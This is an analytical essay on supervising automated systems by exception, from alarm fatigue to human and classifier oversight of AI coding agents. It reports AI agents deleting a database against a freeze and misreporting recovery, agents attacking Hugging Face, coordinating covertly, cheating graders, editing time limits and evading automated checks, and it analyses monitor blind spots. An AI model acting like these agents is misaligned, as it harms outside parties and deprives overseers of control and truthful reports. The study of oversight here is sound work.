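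She also saw a contradiction in asking a person to check the machine. If a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than people, no person can verify its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Asking operators to write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour goes further than Mackworth's results, in which detection declined but did not stop. Her argument about lost skill relied on operator studies and reasoning rather than a direct test. A 1976 report on automated steel plants, cited by Dekker and Woods, supports her account of interventions. Supervisors could not tell how a manual step would interfere with the machine's own corrections, so they often let problems escalate.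 Almost 30 years after her paper, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looked at three technology-dependent fields and concluded that systems had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Alarms as exception reports

Bainbridge accepted that if people cannot watch for rare events, an automatic alarm has to do it. An alarm is a one-line exception report that alerts someone when a reading crosses a threshold. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

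Hospitals have the same problem every day. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, estimated that 85 to 99% of alarm signals needed no clinical intervention. Staff who hear hundreds of these respond more slowly, turn the volume down or switch alarms off, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. The Commission had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, in which 80 patients died and 13 permanently lost some function. Hospitals mostly reported such events voluntarily, so the true number was probably higher.

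Some alarms are false. In 2014 Barbara Drew and her colleagues published a study of alarms from 77 intensive-care beds in San Francisco over 31 days. They checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false. Other alarms are accurate but trivial, such as when a reading crosses its limit for two seconds and returns to normal.

Alarms for rare events can be mostly false even when the monitor is accurate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 monitored hours contain an emergency, and the monitor sounds in 95% of those hours and 5% of the others. On average, it will give 9.5 true alarms and 0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be real. The table compares this monitor with four alternatives.

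| Emergencies detected | Normal hours with a false alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 10 | 499.5 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |

Even perfect detection would hardly change the share of true alarms, because the false ones come from the 9,990 normal hours. Accountants who ignored how rarely a cost variance had a special cause ran into the same problem. The last row shows the usual compromise, a wider threshold, which cuts false alarms by nine-tenths but misses an average of two emergencies over the 10,000 hours, compared with 0.5 for the monitor in the first row. The wider threshold may still be safer. If nurses answer only half of the alarms from the first row's monitor, they reach 47.5% of emergencies in time, but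 if they answer nine-tenths of the alarms from the last row's monitor, they reach 72%.

### Remedies and their results

The aid in Parasuraman's experiment kept people alert when its reliability varied, but no airline would make a good system worse for part of each flight. Bainbridge had already warned against deliberately raising a machine's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the aid.

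Bainbridge preferred to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible. The other experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992 tested whether switching between manual and automatic control hurt performance. Participants did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one to the machine for ten, and then took it back, four times. Automating one task generally improved performance on the others, though the benefit shrank with practice, and people were no worse at the automated task when they took it back. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy found that a ten-minute return to manual control also made people better at detecting the aid's failures afterwards. These laboratory sessions lasted only an hour or two, so they did not test how skills fade over months.

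Hospitals reported larger effects from changing their alarms. A unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital adjusted its default limits and trained its nurses, and its critical monitor alarms fell by 43%. At Boston Medical Center, staff removed some of the heart-rate alarms that stopped by themselves when the reading recovered, and changed others so that a nurse had to respond. Audible alarms on the trial ward fell by 89%, from about 12,500 a day to 1,400, with no reported harm to patients. Both results came from comparing one unit before and after the change. Serious harm from a missed alarm is so rare that a trial of a few weeks on one ward would probably not detect an increase.

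## 2025 and 2026: how people supervise AI agents

People first supervised AI agents that write software through management by consent. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked its user for approval before it changed a file or ran a command, and a developer might answer dozens or hundreds of these permission prompts in a day. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most of its subscription plans so that software checks the agent's actions and the developer hears about only a few of them.

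### How the automated check works

Many users had already stopped reading permission prompts or found ways to avoid them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97% and reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. About half of command-line users had written rules allowing certain commands without a prompt. Many of these rules let any program in a language such as Python run, which is nearly the same as having no limit.

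Under the new "auto mode", actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do edits inside the project folder, because the developer can compare them with earlier versions and undo them. A classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, checks the rest. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans toward blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. Anthropic's tests of the first version show the effect of the slower stage:

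| | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real ones) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented ones) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

As with hospital alarms, fewer false alarms mean more missed exceptions. The slower stage cuts false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions but lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

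The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user wrote as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

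When the classifier blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way to do the job. The software hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Taylor's assistant pointed out the exceptions to the manager, but here the classifier and the agent resolve most of them without the user.

### What users do as they gain experience

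Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of their sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

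Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, in which experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. This would be active management by exception. There are less flattering explanations. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one and have little need to interrupt, so the two rates do not show who supervises more closely. Manual approval was also the default, so some users may have switched it off as soon as they learned how. The people who reach 750 sessions are probably those who liked the tool from the start.

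Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. The researchers could not count the mistakes that users let pass, which would be the missed exceptions. Claude, Anthropic's own model, sorted the reasons, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions to check its work.

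The agent also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and asked for approval of an action in only 11%. In asking for help, it resembles the subordinates in Garicano's model, though Anthropic cautions that it may not be asking at the right moments.

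The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found that more than 80% of long-running turns had little supervision. A user who checks only at the end of a 45-minute turn has to judge all of that work at once.

Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. If companies were saving people's attention for the work most likely to go wrong, complex tasks would probably have more human involvement than simple ones, although a complex task is not always a dangerous one. Claude rated 0.8% of the actions as irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample, some of which may have been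 tests.

### One dangerous command among many

To compare people with the classifier, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what the testers thought was an ordinary coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything harmful. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

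Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 937 commands and allowed 116. A tester reviewing the 116 would have caught six, compared with about 16 if the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been hard for people to spot too, so a human reviewer was a weak second check.

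The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. This drop is consistent with the older research on vigilance. But each tester faced only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

One strength of the design is that testers met one dangerous command among many harmless ones, as a real user would, whereas Olson and Sarter's pilots met a conflict on every descent. Another is that an outside company recorded the decisions. However, the testers were not protecting their own code, and a developer whose work is at stake might read more carefully. Knowing about the evaluation, on the other hand, may have made the testers more careful. The experiment also scored only the dangerous commands.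 A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the result should be read alongside the false alarm rate, which Anthropic measured separately on its own employees' work.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it sells the agent and reports that business customers who adopt auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. I trust the direction of the gap more than its size. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

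The approval rates from ordinary use are weaker evidence. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting a task. Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that users consider plans more carefully. That may be true, but a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users also often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently, so the two rates measure different kinds of decision.

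### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model rated the harm in each session and judged whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

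These percentages don't account for how many sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones, there would be 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If the systems flagged the same number in each mode, auto mode would be much better.

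Users also choose the mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because they contain more of the dangerous work.

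Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its earlier article conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The tests compare the classifier with people who mostly click through approval prompts, so they are much stronger evidence for auto mode for those users than for careful ones.

### Other companies' thresholds

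Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The classifier can open files before it decides, because the safety of running a script depends on its contents. The article has no figure for dangerous actions missed, so the 7% shows how rarely the system interrupts users but not how safe it is.

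Cursor's engineers also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, they concluded that their policy was unclear and rewrote it. Organizations that used human assistants to mark exceptions rarely had such an easy way to test whether the assistants' judgments were consistent.

The customers in Vorwerck's article set some of their thresholds by how much harm a mistake would do. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions in parallel but reviews the agent's comments on other people's code before they go out. An engineering manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Zhou once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and supervised it only by reading the results in the morning, which were three proposed code changes. Anthropic chose these customers,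 and their accounts show how satisfied users work but not how often things go wrong.

### Agents that wait for people

Fewer prompts did not leave Anthropic's own employees with spare attention. In October 2026 the company published a study of its workforce, based on internal records, surveys and interviews with 17 employees. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that agents' working hours overtook human working hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working about six times as many hours as the employees themselves, and in the research departments the ratio was 19 to one.

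About 80% of the time in interactive sessions went to waiting for a person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, gives the figure as 80% of session delays, a weaker claim, but the other accounts describe it as a share of session time. Agents at Anthropic wait for people, the reverse of Toyota, where team leaders wait for workers' calls.

That may be sensible, since a paused agent costs very little, unlike a stopped assembly line. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Idle agents are therefore not by themselves a reason to remove approvals, but they do show that the company could start far more work than its people could direct.

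People could not read all the output either. An engineering or research employee would need 424 hours a week to read everything their interactive sessions produced, so ten hours a week would cover about 2% of it. Finance staff would need 43 hours a week and sales staff 35. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

Employees set up, monitored or coordinated agents in 10% of sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. In a staff survey in April, 20% said their work had moved from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026). The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

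Code commits (saved changes to the code) per engineer rose about fivefold between December 2025 and May 2026. The researchers compared how often people later deleted or reversed AI-written and human-written code, and found no significant difference. This check does not depend on people being willing to report problems, but it misses faults that nobody has found yet. Anthropic is also an unusual employer, and NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports the researchers' caution that much of the economy could not copy its practices.

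Other companies have met the same limit. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The gains from engineers' faster coding stalled unless reviewing kept up, according to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*. One company tried to double its expert reviewers' output with an automated approval process. The reviewers resisted, and the company's leaders considered offering them gift cards.

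### Code that nobody else reads

Software teams usually require a colleague to review a proposed change, known as a pull request, before adding it to the shared code. These reviews leave a record, so researchers can measure human attention without asking people about it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company through a mandate to double output. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began to allow some changes with only automated approval.

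If the volume and the shares cover the same period, the number of unreviewed changes rose from 11 to 99 for every 100 changes that developers had originally proposed. The number that people reviewed also rose, from 89 to 211. A manager who looked only at the reviewers' output would see it more than double and could miss the ninefold rise in unreviewed changes.

At this company, the AI-written changes that people did review drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance. They were also larger, with a median of 66 lines compared with 41. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. It also describes earlier research in which people often steered an agent through its changes instead of reviewing the code independently.

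Management by exception recommends spending more time on fewer changes, provided that the right changes reach the reviewer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they do. In open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes to it, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. A threshold based on risk would probably have given these contributors slower approval and more scrutiny than core members.

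*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. A second person reviewed about 80% of the changes without traces of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people caused it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, but this group's work was already reviewed less often than others' in early 2024, before agents were in use, when its rate was about 50%. The most productive contributors may also be the most skilled, but they have the least time to check their own agents' work.

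### Who handles the exceptions

In all of these cases the agents do the routine work and people handle the rest, but economic theory allows for the reverse. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs extend Garicano's model to include AI agents, run on computing power, that can be either routine workers or problem solvers. If the agents know about as much as the routine workers, people move into problem solving and firms become smaller and less productive. If the agents know as much as the problem solvers, people move into routine work and firms become larger and more productive.

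Some of the stops in Anthropic's February study already resemble the second case. The agent needed a password or other access in 12% of all stops, and diagnostic information or test results in 21%. A user can often supply these without knowing more than the agent does. But workers in models of this kind recognize the problems they cannot solve, so no one in the models has to check for work that looks finished but is wrong, which is the main task of someone reviewing an agent's code.

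The EU's AI Act does assign that task to people. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. The overseer must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A separate article requires the organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

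These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most coding agents fall outside the high-risk categories.

The article does not require a person to approve each action, and it sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires, with some exceptions, that at least two qualified people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. As with a second pilot in the cockpit, the second check may add little if both people understand the situation in the same way.

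## 2025 and 2026: whether the old failures recur with AI agents

An overseer who can stop an AI system still has to find out that it needs stopping. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Lemkin was working with one agent and could check its claims, but in 2026 agents caused trouble where far fewer people were watching.

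### Who noticed, and when

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards. It had not given the agents internet access, and it expected most of them to work separately. But since May, agents had been leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software, and they had also found ways to reach the internet through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day give these dates:

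| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet and use the message board | An internal team sees some of this |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity | On-call staff trace it to the test and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | An alert follows the failure of the overloaded server | Responders repair it, but their leaders do not learn of the message board or see why it matters |
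| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder that week |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | The public |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 20 | The two companies compare stolen credentials | OpenAI links the intrusion to its own agents |

OpenAI's staff had therefore seen agents on the internet about eight weeks before the company connected them with the intrusion. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its own data.

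The monitoring tool flagged the exception as it should have, and the failure came afterward. Unusual network activity is normal in a hacking test, so the activity on June 27 probably looked routine. Engineers had made a similar judgment when they kept reclassifying damage to the shuttle's O-rings as acceptable. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasizes missed warning signs and weak governance, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

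According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), investigators found that none of the approximately 1,200 agents reported the problem to OpenAI either, and that only a handful considered doing so. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

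OpenAI told the public about its role one day after it made the link. It was slower to report another case, in which agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on June 18. OpenAI knew about the entry in August but did not report it to the Australian government until September 10, twelve weeks after it happened. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company had also kept quiet for weeks about agents that used the wiki as a message board. People who must report their organization's failures to a regulator have the same reasons to delay as a subordinate reporting to a boss.

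Legal reporting requirements may not help much. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents only after a model is on the market. The model that did most of the work in the Hugging Face breach was for internal research.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security commentator's reading of that report, describes a problem that Anthropic learned of only from the damage. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this.

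The same report disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, a filter meant to block help with biological weapons was off for all traffic from outside contractors who rated the models' answers. The same setting also turned off the log of what the filter would have flagged, across about 133 million exchanges. A later review of stored transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse. Taylor had assigned a clerk to chase late reports, because a missing report looks the same as a clean one. Comparing the number of flags from the contractors' traffic with its normal level would have served the same purpose here, since the number would have dropped to zero.

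### When a reward works like a target

Thresholds became distorted too, sometimes before anyone had decided what a result meant. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained details of the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such attempts:

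| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If a company required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of the three ways of handling cheating. None of the three is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR regards none of the figures as robust and relied on other evidence to conclude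 that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

The American headquarters in Vietnam had a similar problem when it decided which bodies and which guerrillas to count, but METR published all three results. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI a right of review, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

OpenAI's investigation suggests that some of this behavior comes from training. During training, a model receives a reward for completing a task, and whatever it did to earn the reward becomes more likely in future. When the proper tools did not work, some agents found unauthorized ways to finish and received the reward anyway. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it got access to the original, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI found that such behavior became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the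 main model in the Hugging Face incident. It says only that the training may have contributed to the incident.

Rewarding an agent only for its result is like paying a manager a bonus only for meeting the budget. Training selects behavior that passes the check, whether or not the agent wants the reward as a manager wants a bonus.

Deming had warned that people would distort the figures or the system if they had to meet goals beyond its capacity. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's hacking test, no model had ever solved 198. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

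(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

Some of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. Giving agents more time to work on a task made the problem worse, because it made them more likely to join the message board.

The incident also complicates the advice to make checks unpredictable. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. But some had read a published description of the test, which said that the grader also checked the method. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy this second check, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not have. Uncertainty about a check deters a person who fears being caught and can choose to work honestly, but these agents responded by looking for more ways to satisfy the grader.

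### What a low stop rate can show

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that about one agent action in 47,000 is stopped, or about 21 in a million. At that rate a superior who sees only the exceptions sees almost nothing of what the agents do. The low rate could mean that the agents are very safe, that the filter is very poor, or something in between. Each row of this table, for a million actions, gives the same stop rate:

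| Dangerous actions | Share the filter catches | Actions stopped | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 21, all false alarms | 0 |
| 21 | 100% | 21 | 0 |
| 100 | 21% | 21 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 21 | 979 |

To tell the rows apart, somebody has to look at actions that the filter allowed. If a reviewer checks n of them at random and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of missed dangers is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. To show that this rate is lower than one in 47,000, the reviewer would need to find nothing wrong in

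3 × 47,000 = 141,000

actions. At one minute each, that would take 2,350 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The sample does not need to grow with the number of agents, so a large company could afford it. But the figure assumes that a reviewer always recognizes a dangerous action, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment usually did not.

AI models do the first review of the internal traffic that Anthropic samples. According to ai.rud.is, one of these monitors reads 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of most other traffic in which models use tools. After another filter, about 50 cases a week reach human researchers. According to the same commentary, all the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

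At that rate, a monitor has a 2% chance of reading at least one of ten bad actions, and it would take about 350 bad actions to give it an even chance. A small random sample is useful for estimating how common a problem is, but it is likely to miss a rare one. Like anyone who sets a threshold, Anthropic had to decide which traffic to sample heavily before it knew where trouble would occur.

A falling stop rate can also be a bad sign. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior was obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and shared it. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to evade detection. Toyota's managers similarly thought that a line that ran 100% of the time had a problem.

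A reviewer who reads only an agent's finished work can miss its failures. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where researchers tested agents on ordinary lab tasks. Some results looked complete, but closer review found that the agent had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The paper also cites an automated research system from the company Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. If the edit had worked, a report of late experiments would have shown no exception, because the system would have changed the standard. Passi and Singh also argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because users become complacent.

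Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument about lost skill to people who supervise agents. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also warn that, because AI developers often train models on human feedback, supervisors who approve work they have not read could teach the next model that such work is good. The paper is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and it does not test whether this feedback loop occurs. Such a loop would be a new kind of failure, because Taylor's manager could neglect a report without making the workers worse at their jobs.

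### Agents compared with human subordinates

Investigators can learn far more about what an agent did than about what a person did. McNamara's analysts could estimate how inflated the body counts were but could not establish why. OpenAI's investigators used AI monitors to search the actions and written reasoning of millions of past runs. They found that agents had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records to deceive the automated graders, and that the agents' reasoning openly described these attempts. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

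Logs can be missing, altered or misleading. Anthropic had no logs for the agents that deleted the jobs. The agents inside OpenAI's systems read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent that could use such credentials to alter a record would be in the position of Nick Leeson, who traded for Barings and also controlled the office that recorded his trades. A model's written reasoning may also be misleading, since research that Mitchell and colleagues cite found that it does not always reflect what drove the model's actions.

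A company can run an agent again under different conditions, which Barings could not do with Leeson. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often its models attacked systems outside their assignment. Preliminary results suggested that this tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. Such an experiment can separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model. Researchers who studied strict and flexible superiors could not run experiments like this and could not settle the direction of cause and effect.

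None of the 1,200 agents reported the attack, although they have no promotion or pension to protect and so should not be affected by the fear that kept hospital staff and army officers quiet. Training that rewards finishing the task but not raising a concern may be enough to keep agents silent. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and described the tasks as having no "safe exit". Toyota had to keep encouraging its workers to pull the cord, even though they had a team leader whose job was to respond.

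Copies of one model can also make the same mistakes. If a filter misses 11% of dangerous actions and an unrelated filter has the same miss rate, only about 1.2% will get past both. If the second filter is a copy that makes the same errors, 11% will still get past both. The same applies to the agents being supervised. Two hundred machinists will rarely all find the same loophole, but in OpenAI's test one agent could post a method that the others then used. Agents also adopted one another's goals. One noted that it should not do unauthorized harm to a real company and paused, but another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Morrison and Milliken described how new employees learn from colleagues what not to question, but that takes months.

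A model now often also does the job of Taylor's assistant, who marked the exceptions, and agents seem to treat automated checks differently from checks by people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. According to The Next Web's summary of one finding, the agents got around automated checks at OpenAI and at Hugging Face but tried less hard to avoid being noticed by people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Training may explain this, since automated graders give most of the rewards. If so, replacing human reviewers with models means relying on the kind of supervision that agents have had the most practice at getting past.

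People can't take back the job of reviewing the agents' work, because the agents produce more than anyone can read. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

### The best case for supervising agents by exception

Taylor's manager depended on what workers wrote on their cards. A filter for agents can read each action before it takes effect, so the agent's honesty matters much less. The filter also does not tire, and in Anthropic's experiment it stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did.

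A filter can also improve quickly. The safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the filter against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. The new filter caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic could give the new filter to every user, whereas a shop that learned of a fault in its inspections would have had to retrain every inspector.

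The filter can prevent serious mistakes. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of software and had prepared deletions that would have ended training work on hundreds of AI chips. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the report on a public website. The filter stopped both. A person who received an exception report the next day could have done little about either.

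The strongest argument is about false alarms. In the workshop with 200 jobs a day, each false alarm takes up to twenty minutes of the superior's time, so the threshold has to be wide. When a filter wrongly blocks an agent, the agent usually finds another way to do the job and nobody has to look. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 40 of 10,000 harmless actions and the agent safely works around 36 of the blocks, so that the superior sees only four. The company could make the filter strict enough to cause 400 false alarms, and at the same rate the superior would still see only 40. Hospitals have never had this option, because a nurse has to answer every alarm.

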